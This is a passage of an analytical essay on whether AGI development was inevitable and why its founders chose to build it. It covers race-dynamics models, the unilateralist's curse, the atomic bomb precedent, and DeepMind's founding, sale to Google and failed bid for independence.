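If building is safe, a developer does better by building, whether or not its rival builds. If building is always fatal, the developer does better by holding back, even if its rival builds. Between these extremes, it does better by doing what its rival does.

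With these payoffs, the middle case covers every chance of destruction from 45% to 90%. Grace says she made the numbers up, and ten units is a very small loss to assign to the end of the world. If extinction counts as a loss of a hundred units, the lower limit falls to about 8% and the upper limit stays at 90%. The typical machine learning researcher in the surveys she cites put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10%, close to that lower limit.

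Over this wide range, whether to build depends on what you expect the other side to do. The claim that development is inevitable can therefore be self-fulfilling. If each lab is convinced that the others will go ahead, each has a reason to go ahead too, and each new lab is further evidence for the rest. Two players who expected restraint from each other could both hold back without regretting it.

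The main reply is that there were always more than two players. If each of five possible builders has a 90% chance of holding back, and they decide independently, all five hold back 59% of the time. With twenty builders, the figure is 12%. Some builders will also think the danger is negligible, so they will see themselves as playing the game in the top row. The companies that bid for Hinton's firm wanted better products, and an agreement among worried researchers would not have stopped them. The charge of self-fulfilling prophecy is therefore fairer when applied to the labs that set out to build AGI than to the growth of AI in general.

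Grace responds that coordination doesn't require everyone to sign a treaty. People everywhere avoid eating sand, for example, because they know it is bad for them. If AI is dangerous enough, spreading good information might achieve much of the coordination needed. I think this is too optimistic for the cases that matter most, where the danger is uncertain and the profits come before the harm.

### Technologies that people delayed or gave up

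History is a better test than invented payoffs. Grace lists about ten valuable technologies that people slowed down out of caution or for ethical reasons. Some of her examples, and some of Joy's, are stronger than others.

- Biological weapons. The United States renounced them in 1969 and the treaty opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no system of inspections.
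- Editing human embryos. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Scientists in most countries had held back without a binding treaty. But any national advantage would take a generation to appear, and in 2025 some American start-ups announced plans to work on embryo editing.
- Human cloning. Scottish scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by 2018, yet nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. Many countries forbid it, and few people want it.
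- Recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms. Leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments in 1974, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions, and then resumed. Bacteria were making human insulin by 1978.
- Nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them now. Making the fuel requires large plants that inspectors can find.
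- Fracking. France banned it in 2011, while the United States used it to become the world's largest producer of oil and gas.
- A vaccine against strep A bacteria. Grace blames an American rule that held up human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. The rule went in 2006, but no company had brought a vaccine to market by 2025, so it was not the only obstacle.

These cases show that people don't always develop valuable technologies as fast as they can, but they give much less support to the hope of stopping one permanently. Restraint lasted longest where cheating brought little quick advantage or needed equipment that was hard to hide. Advanced AI falls far short of the first condition, since a better model can earn money within weeks, but it partly meets the second because it needs chips and power stations. Judging by these cases, governments that wanted to delay advanced AI could realistically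 have aimed for some years, but not for a permanent worldwide ban.

Trying to slow AI down could also have backfired. Grace reports the worry that criticism and regulation would mostly hold back the friendliest and most careful companies and leave the reckless ones in front. She also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected a campaign for regulation to fail because voters and politicians like technology. He also expected it to turn AI researchers against the people worried about safety. Grace replied that many AI researchers share the worry about safety and do not want to destroy the world either.

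### Bans and pauses in 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, published an open letter asking every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab announced a pause in response.

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so the bill would ban AGI as well.

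Some of the labs' employees support Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, but says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It has not become law, and no ban or pause binds the leading labs.

Vinge would have recognized the arguments on both sides. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump, speaking to the United Nations that week, said "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar said that some people in the technology industry objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. To address this objection, the bill would make such an agreement a goal of American foreign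 policy, backed by export controls.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, still holds a version of the inevitability claim. According to Quartz, he called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" in a January 2026 essay. He has also asked for more government oversight than Trump wants, which is consistent with this view if oversight can shape AI's arrival without preventing it.

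The second claim is stronger in 2026 than it was when the labs began, because more companies know how to build advanced AI and have more money to do it with. The third has gained less support. Even if Legg's dates turn out about right, the founders helped bring that about, so the timing can't show what would have happened without them. The lack of a binding ban is evidence that one is politically difficult, but weaker evidence that one was impossible in 2010 or 2015, when the field was smaller and hardly anyone with power had tried.

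## How did a danger become a reason to build?

People who accept that AGI is coming don't have to build it. They can study how to make it safe and publish the results, press existing developers to be careful, or campaign for laws. Going from "it is coming anyway" to "so we should build it" requires several further claims, which the labs' founders often left unstated.

### The hidden premises

1. The group is more careful than the developers it would displace.
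2. Its care survives years of competition for money, staff and results.
3. Being at the frontier, among the most capable systems, allows better safety research or gives influence that outsiders can't get.
4. Its entry doesn't speed things up much, either directly or by making rivals hurry.

Some of these premises are in tension. A lab large enough to influence the field is probably large enough to speed it up. A similar tension concerns replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if you did not. Founders can avoid hastening AGI only if others would do the same technical work without them, but they can do good only if nobody else would do it as carefully. Both can be true, since careful people may be rarer than capable ones, but each claim needs its own evidence.

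Some of the people involved argued about these questions in October 2013, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Luke Muehlhauser met Holden Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student at Stanford. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Karnofsky expected that many of the hardest safety problems would be best solved later, with help from more advanced AI. This view supports the third premise. Yudkowsky answered that there might be no time left by then.

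Karnofsky and Amodei also thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety in a useful way, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. If it is easy, careful outsiders might improve the existing labs without starting another. If it is hard, a new lab can control its own conduct but shouldn't expect to change its rivals.

### Four plans

The argument for building led different groups to different plans.

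- Build a provably safe system first. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to solve the theory and then build a machine whose goals would stay fixed while it rewrote itself. This plan needs a slow method to beat quicker ones.
- Give one careful lab a long lead. DeepMind's founders hoped to get far enough ahead to stop and work on safety before the last step. The plan fails if any rival catches up, even a careful one.
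- Spread the power among many. OpenAI's founders began with the idea that no single company should control AGI. That helps against a would-be dictator, but every additional developer is another possible source of an accident.
- Set standards from the frontier. Anthropic's founders thought a lab could do good without finishing first, if rivals copied its precautions and governments listened to it. To stay near the front, it has to keep building more capable systems.

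These plans can defeat one another. Anyone who starts a second lab to spread power also shortens the first lab's lead.

Yudkowsky doubted that a careless project could be made safe late in its development. In the transcript of the 2013 meeting, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he says its builders would need to have worked with safety in mind "from the ground up". Muehlhauser added that the quickest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning, built very differently from a system designed for safety. If so, careful builders would start at a disadvantage. Steinhardt thought it was more a matter of degree, and that the more safety research people did in advance, the later a project could add safety measures. On his view, researchers could help whoever was ahead without owning a lab.

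### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if other developers reach AGI first and 10% if a careful group does. The group has a 20% chance of being first. If it enters, and nothing else changes, the total risk is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%

Entering therefore cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, but it helps only if the added racing raises everyone's risk by less than that. Racing leaves less time to prepare, and it can also lead each developer to skip tests it would otherwise have run.

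| Chance of being first | Risk if others win | Risk if the group wins | Total risk before added racing | Added racing that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 18% | 2 points |
| 5% | 20% | 10% | 19.5% | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| 20% | 20% | 18% | 19.6% | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 20% | 0% | 16% | 4 points |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 42% | 8 points |

Even a perfectly safe group removes only 4 points of risk if it has a one-in-five chance of winning. On paper, raising that chance to one in two without making the group any safer does more good than making it perfectly safe. So a group that accepts the argument for building has a reason to compete harder, which might cancel the benefit. If competition makes the group less careful and its own risk rises from 10% to 15%, the benefit at a one-in-five chance of winning halves to 1 point.

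A group can reduce the total risk much more if it also influences its rivals. Suppose its example persuades the other developers to lower their risk from 20% to 18%. Even with only a 5% chance of winning, the group then cuts the total risk to 17.6%, and most of that reduction comes from what its rivals do. A lab that hopes to set standards can therefore justify itself without expecting to win, but it needs evidence that rivals copy it.

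The effect also depends on whom the group displaces. The 20% figure could be an average of two developers with equal chances, one with a 10% risk and the other with a 30% risk. If the new group takes its whole one-in-five chance from the reckless developer, the total risk falls to 16%. If it takes it all from the careful one, the total stays at 20%, even before counting any added racing. A lab that recruits mainly from other safety-minded labs could easily be in this second position.

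Several careful groups may make the same calculation at once. Suppose all new labs are equally likely to win, and the existing developers together are four times as likely to win as any one new lab. Each entrant adds 1.5 points to everyone's risk. The first reduces the total from 20% to 19.5%. The second raises it slightly, to 19.7%, because it takes some of its chance of winning from the first careful lab. With five entrants the total is 21.9%, worse than if none had entered, even though each could have justified entering with the calculation for a single entrant.

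### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, later translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His example is a scientist offered a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no research on them, but points out, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover noted that a hired killer could use the same excuse, since someone else can always be found to do the killing. Yet he thought the excuse was hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

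His main answer was to count the side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for useful research instead, while whoever takes the job in their place might not have done anything useful otherwise. Accepting the job makes the work more respectable among colleagues. Refusing on principle does a little to change opinion and leaves the scientist free to campaign without looking like a hypocrite. The job may also change the scientist, especially one who plans to work slowly in secret, because a habit of deception is hard to confine to one part of life.

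Glover also described spirals, in which each person who joins makes others more likely to join. A respected researcher who founds an AGI lab may start one by convincing investors and students that the goal is realistic. Glover admitted that side effects won't always settle whether someone should take part, because we can imagine a scientist who has no influence, a large family to feed and no other job.

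Glover treated very small harms separately. In his best-known case, 100 bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but they all still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, which he called the principle of divisibility. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) describes the same difficulty for consequentialism, which is that enough acts of a certain kind do harm even though no single act seems to make a difference.

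"Someone else will" is a better defence for joining an AI lab than for starting one. An engineer who takes an existing job at a lab resembles the chemist, because another engineer would probably have filled it. The founder of an additional lab is more like another bandit, because the new lab adds to the money, staff and competition already in the field.

Glover's paper supports the founders' case on one point. He discussed a principle he took from the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn: evil may come into the world, but not through me. Glover admired people who live by it but doubted that it always leads to the right decision, because others may suffer when one person refuses to be involved in evil. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the paper, explains his view that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. If a careful group really would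 lower the risk, wanting to avoid involvement would be a poor reason to stay out.

### If the cautious stay away

The mathematical physicist John Baez raised a related worry with Yudkowsky in an interview, *This Week's Finds (Week 313)* (Baez, 2011). If naturally cautious people avoid a dangerous line of research, he reasoned, those who pursue it will be less cautious than average, so the first people to create a truly powerful AI might well be people who underestimated it. He had the same concern about geoengineering, the use of large engineering projects to counter global warming.

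Yudkowsky agreed that "you aren't going to stop people from trying to develop AI." He guessed that the first AI to pass some threshold of self-improvement would win everything, and he thought careless developers had an advantage because they were solving an easier problem. He wanted the most capable people to work on a cautious project or stay out of the field. He also wanted reckless projects to look stupid. He thought calling them dangerous would not help, because danger attracts ambitious people, some of whom find the idea of destroying the world easier to bear than never amounting to much.

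The selection effect that Baez described is a good reason for cautious people not to leave the whole field to others, but a weaker reason for them to found a lab. They could instead join an existing developer, where each of them would replace someone less careful without adding a competitor. Selection also operates among people who fear AGI, since those who start companies to build it are likely to be the ones most confident in their ability to control it.

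### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* models mathematically how competition affects caution. According to MIRI's *New Paper*, Carl Shulman worked on it while he was a research fellow at MIRI, so people close to the first labs had this analysis two years before OpenAI began.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

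A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/µ.
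- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. This costs it ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the cost are equal. That point is a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Setting s × e/µ equal to 1/n gives

s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. The table uses the paper's formulas with µ = 2 and e = 1.

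| What each team knows | Disaster with two teams | Disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When teams know nothing, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33%. With five teams, halving the enmity between them cuts the chance from 60% to 20%. More information also raises the chance of disaster in this table, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to take risks. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

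The results cast doubt on the premise that teams can stay careful while competing. In the five-team race with no information, every team ends up at a safety level of 0.4, whatever its founders intended. If one team insisted on complete safety while the other four stayed at 0.4, its chance of winning would drop from 20% to about 3%.

But Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team knows exactly how dangerous its own choices are. The founders complained mainly that their rivals did not understand the danger. A team that wrongly thinks it is safe will take more risks than the model predicts, so displacing it would do more good. The model also leaves out time, so it doesn't account for the possibility that adding a team makes AGI arrive sooner.

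The paper recommends building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. For a worried researcher in 2013, that advice favoured joining the most careful existing lab over founding a rival.

### The unilateralist's curse

Things can go wrong even without competition. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom could take some step alone. Each estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The decision then rests with whoever has the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to be too high.

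If p is the chance that one person wrongly thinks a harmful step is good, the chance that at least one of N people does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the true value of the step is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Then p, the chance that any one person acts, is about 16%. The chance that someone acts is 29% with two people, about 50% with four, and 82% with ten, even though nobody in this model is selfish or biased.

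Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share their evidence, hold a vote, or demand a higher estimate before going ahead. In one version of the model, where plans are neutral on average, someone who knows that three others could take the same step should act only if its estimated value is more than one standard deviation above neutral. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that the curse does not affect every group of independent agents, because people who allow for it largely avoid it.

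The decision to found an AGI lab fits the pattern fairly well. Many people in the field could have tried, and those who thought it a bad idea did something else. A vote among the labs wouldn't correct this. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote limited to people able to act may leave out those who judged the step harmful and so never acquired the ability to take it. A meeting of lab leaders would likewise leave out the researchers who decided against building AGI.

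The model doesn't fit this case perfectly, because it assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it, while the argument for building depends on the idea that it matters who builds. The model also assumes that people make errors independently, but people who read the same books and blogs probably make some of the same mistakes, so even their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks.

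Another objection is that progress often depends on people who ignore their peers. The paper's own example is Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that acting alone is usually beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. A simpler reply for AGI is that a good record of acting alone in ordinary matters is weak evidence about a step that could kill everyone, because nobody could learn from the mistake.

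### The atomic bomb physicists

The closest historical precedent is the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years because he feared what it could do. German scientists then split the uranium atom. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American programme, because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first.

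Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, reasoned similarly. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls realising in February 1939 that a bomb was possible and trying to push the thought out of his mind. He worried that other scientists, particularly in Germany, "may not have the same moral scruples". When Germany invaded Poland, he decided to work on a bomb so that nobody would use one. He thought Hitler would not dare to use a bomb if Britain could threaten to retaliate.

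The fear of a German bomb turned out to be mistaken. Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* recounts that Germany decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942. Its physicists expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The American project continued, and at its peak cost 0.4% of annual US output. Belfield argues that the project's main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade.

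The decade is a guess. Roosevelt approved the programme in October 1941, more than two years after the letter, so the letter alone did not start the sprint. The fear was also reasonable when Szilard acted on it. Nobody outside Germany could have known in 1939 what its government would decide in 1942, and even a small chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb was a strong reason to start.

What happened later is harder to defend. Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in early 1944 and soon saw that Germany could hardly match an effort that large. He writes in *Rotblat Account* that in March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late in the year Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he left on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist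 to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

Other scientists had joined for the same reason and stayed after it disappeared. The explanation Rotblat heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilard asking for limits on the bomb's use, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan the next month.

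Bostrom's group uses Rotblat as a possible example of the unilateralist's curse, because he confided his discovery to colleagues after first resolving to tell nobody. Other physicists had made the same discovery, so he is also an example of replaceability.

Belfield found the same mistake in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem and believed he was helping to save the world. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four missiles, compared with about 40 for the United States. But Belfield chose cases in which the race was an illusion, and he acknowledges that rivals have also been underestimated. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten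 years to build an atomic bomb, and it took four, with the help of spies.

The precedent doesn't show that the AGI labs were wrong about their rivals, which were real by 2015. A country that built the bomb could also expect to control it and so protect itself against an enemy's bomb, whereas an AI that nobody can control would threaten its makers even if they built it first. On the other hand, the physicists worked for a government that decided what to do with the bomb, while the founders of AI labs at least began with some control over their own companies.

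The physicists' experience is most useful as evidence of what happens to people's motives inside a project. Rotblat had joined because of a specific fear, so when the facts changed, he could tell that his reason for joining no longer applied. Forty years later, he still could not promise that he would act differently in a similar situation. People who build AGI because someone somewhere will otherwise build it have a reason that is much harder to disprove, so they are less likely to notice when to stop.

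## What did DeepMind's founders expect one careful lab to achieve?

In August 2009, a year before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg published a blog post called "Funding safe AGI". He had won a $10,000 prize in the Singularity Institute's name, but he disagreed with its plan. As he saw it from outside, the institute considered AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could produce anything safe. He thought "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" meant almost certain failure.

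He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm. It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and take on new teams with new ideas. Researchers would develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the focus would move to making its design as safe as possible.

The appeal of backing several teams can be shown with invented numbers. If each team has an independent 5% chance of finding a workable route to AGI, the chance that at least one of ten teams finds one is about 40%. But this also makes AGI eight times as likely to emerge from the parent's own laboratories as it would be with one team, so the parent would need to be able to tell when a team was getting close. It would also have no control over the teams it dropped, which could take their ideas to a less careful backer.

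In a 2011 interview, when DeepMind was already running, Legg explained why he would leave so much of the safety work until late. Asked whether researchers should make AI provably friendly before they tried to solve AGI, he called it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Researchers did not agree on what intelligence is or how to measure it, let alone on how a human-level system would work. He thought they could usefully study some theoretical questions in advance, but he expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. One reader objected that understanding a design is different from building it, and that people could check a whole family of designs for safety before trying any of them. That order would be better if it were possible, but nobody has yet managed it.

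In the same interview Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He said he didn't know how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction in the year or so after human-level AI. "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," he said, adding that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He thought prolonged suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently.

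Legg's plan depends heavily on how quickly a human-level system would improve. He expected its builders to make it significantly superhuman before it started improving itself. Progress from then on, he said, "could be very fast, could be impossible". While people are doing the improving, they can stop and check what they have. But if the machine takes over that work within days, a safety effort that begins at the first sign of serious progress may begin too late.

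He said awareness of the risk was too low, but he kept fairly quiet about it because he thought an arms race might follow if large companies and governments "start to secretly panic".

### One lab with a long lead

Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London, where both were researchers. At 13, Hassabis had been the second-best chess player in the world for his age. He later designed video games, then went back to university for a doctorate in neuroscience because he thought he needed to understand the brain before he could build AI. In *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, Mallaby (2026) describes the two bonding in 2009 over a lecture on the danger of advanced AI, which may have been the Halloween talk that Wood recorded. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was an old friend of Hassabis who had started a telephone helpline for young Muslims.

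Hassabis announced DeepMind's approach at the Singularity Summit in August 2010. He proposed to borrow the brain's general methods, such as the way it replays experiences during sleep. Some researchers had tried to write down all the rules of thought, and others were trying to copy the brain's wiring. DeepMind planned to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else.

Mallaby writes that Hassabis, though never part of the Singularity crowd, shared its assumption that AI was most likely to be safe under a "singleton", a single project or authority with no serious rival. He wanted to bring the best researchers into one organisation, where they would slow down as they neared the goal and finish the work in seclusion. His models were the Manhattan Project and *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted boy who trains on a space station to save humanity from aliens. DeepMind's first office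 was near the pedestrian crossing in Bloomsbury where Leo Szilard is said to have thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Mallaby recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Hassabis thought the location was perfect, "because we are the new Manhattan Project".

This plan is narrower than the one in Legg's post because it puts everyone in one company. Some of Legg's idea survived inside DeepMind, where competing teams ranked their programs on an internal leaderboard, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the magazine *1843*.

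How much could such a lab slow down? Suppose it has D months of work left at full speed, and its nearest rival is L months behind. If the lab slows to a fraction f of its full speed, it will finish in D/f months, while the rival will finish in D + L. The lab stays ahead only if

D/f < D + L

so the extra time, D/f − D, has to be shorter than L. The lead is all the time the lab has to spend on caution. With a year of work left and an 18-month lead, it can slow to just over 40% of full speed. With a six-month lead it can only slow to about two-thirds, and with no lead it can't slow down at all without losing.

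In practice, the leading lab would be worse off than this, because a rival can shorten the gap by hiring its staff or reading its papers. DeepMind published its main results, partly because good scientists want to publish. Seclusion would have reduced leaks, but the Manhattan Project had Soviet spies even at its fenced site in the New Mexico desert. The plan also doesn't account for a rival that speeds up once it guesses why the leading lab has gone quiet.

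For several years DeepMind seemed to be ahead. Its programs learned to play Atari games in 2013, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. Hassabis told his staff that the company's technology was better than its competitors'.

Around 2019, over dinner in Silicon Valley, an OpenAI executive proposed that if either lab got close to AGI, it should tell the other, and the two teams should then work together so that neither cut corners on safety. People who knew of the offer say that Hassabis preferred to carry on alone. He had reason to distrust OpenAI, which its founders had started as a rival to DeepMind. But the proposal was close to what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had recommended in their model of the race. DeepMind was also about to fall behind, because it had underestimated how much language models would gain from size,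 and without a lead it could slow down safely only if its rivals agreed to do the same.

### The terms of the sale

On 26 January 2014, Google announced that it was buying DeepMind. Accounts of the price range from $600 million to about $650 million. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (Knowles, 2026), a review of Mallaby's book, puts Hassabis's share at $136 million.

People disagree about whether Hassabis had to sell DeepMind. Hodson writes that the company had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for its research by making games. Mallaby thinks the work needed far more capital than an independent British company could have raised. Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis lost interest after a dinner with Mark Zuckerberg. He had brought up virtual reality and 3D printing as a test, and Zuckerberg was just as excited about those as about AI. Hassabis turned down Elon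 Musk because Musk had no serious computing power. He hoped to use Google's without giving up control.

The founders therefore asked for more than money, and Google agreed that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for weapons and that a board would oversee what the company built. Efrati (2014), *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported the news the same day. Five years later Hodson, citing a person familiar with the deal, reported that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. The agreement, which senior London barristers drew up, gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever someone created it. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on that board.

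On paper this was a major concession, because Google was paying over half a billion dollars for a company and agreeing not to control the AGI it existed to build. The promise was also easy to make in 2014, when most people at Google would have expected AGI to be decades away, if it came at all.

One weakness of the agreement was that it took effect when AGI existed, and people still don't agree on what counts as AGI. If the technology arrives as a series of somewhat better products, each useful to Google and none clearly AGI, there may never be a clear point at which the board should take charge. Giving the board power over any system above some measured level of ability would have avoided this, but in 2014 nobody knew what to measure.

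The public learned almost nothing about the ethics board. The Guardian repeatedly asked DeepMind and Google who sat on it and whether it had met, and got one on-the-record answer, from Hassabis in January 2016: "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well." He added that it was an internal board.

The board's only known meeting was five months earlier, in August 2015, at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the networking site LinkedIn, attended and heard DeepMind's plans. In December Musk helped to launch OpenAI, with Hoffman among its donors. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because he had invited them in good faith and they had "used what they had heard to double-cross him". If there were no other meetings, "progressing very well" overstated the board's progress, because it had met only once and two of its outside members had gone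 on to back a competitor.

The founders wanted outsiders who understood AI, took the danger seriously and were important enough for Google to listen to. In 2015 few people met all three conditions, and several of those who did wanted to build AGI themselves.

### Project Mario

In 2015 Google reorganised into a group of companies under a new parent, Alphabet. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become one of the separate companies, as Google's self-driving car project soon did. Alphabet executives, including finance chief Ruth Porat, opposed this. They argued that AI was too strategic for Google to give up and that DeepMind had no customer besides Google.

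DeepMind's founders kept trying to win independence in a campaign called Project Mario, which Mallaby covers in a full chapter. He had over thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, so the story comes largely from one side of the negotiation. He also spoke to about a hundred other people, including Suleyman, who is now estranged from Hassabis. Hassabis didn't like him writing about the attempts to leave, which makes the chapter more credible. Other journalists have confirmed the outline from their own sources.

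The founders' first design was a "3-3-3" board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Google and independent outsiders. If DeepMind and Google disagreed, whichever side persuaded two of the three outsiders would have the five votes needed to win. To the founders' credit, this design would have denied automatic control to them as well as to Google. It would still have depended on who chose the outsiders and how much they knew. Part-time board members tend to rely on the people who run the company for information, and here those people would have been one side of the dispute.

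In 2016 DeepMind and Google got as far as a term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal, but Google then reversed its position. By this time Sundar Pichai was running Google, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who cared more about AGI than he did, had stepped back from daily business. Hassabis and other leaders still told DeepMind's staff at a retreat in Scotland in 2017 that they planned to break away from Google.

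Google had not agreed to pay for an independent DeepMind, so the founders planned to collect $5 billion in outside pledges. Hoffman promised $1 billion, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby's book. About two years after the SpaceX meeting, Hassabis was relying on one of the guests who had angered him. According to the same article, lawyers and bankers worked for three years to persuade Google to let the company go.

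DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, or roughly $360 million, so the $5 billion in pledges would have covered losses of that size for almost fourteen years. But its costs rose, and British company filings show operating expenses of over $9.6 billion in the five years to 2024. At that average of about $1.9 billion a year, $5 billion would last less than three years. DeepMind also had revenue of over $7.8 billion in the same period, all of it from other parts of Google.

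An independent DeepMind would therefore have needed a product or a new funder by the early 2020s, just as competition became fierce. It might have found one, as other labs have since raised much larger sums from investors who expected a return. But the founders wanted to get away from Google's profit motive, and new investors would probably have pressed them for profit too.

Google had some good arguments against giving DeepMind autonomy. It had bought the company and was covering its losses. Its shareholders could reasonably ask why it should hand the most valuable technology it might ever own to a board on which it had a third of the votes. Nobody had shown that Hassabis would control AGI more safely than Pichai. People who know Hassabis say he wanted autonomy partly because he believed he was the scientist best placed to develop AI safely. The heads of rival labs believe the same about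 themselves. Mallaby told Axios that "the classic criticism" of Hassabis is that his wish to be the person who brings AI to the world is "messianic" and distorts DeepMind's mission.

The talks lasted five years, until the spring of 2021. By then the options included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). In late April DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Singh adds that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The 3-3-3 plan was meant to prevent such a Google majority.

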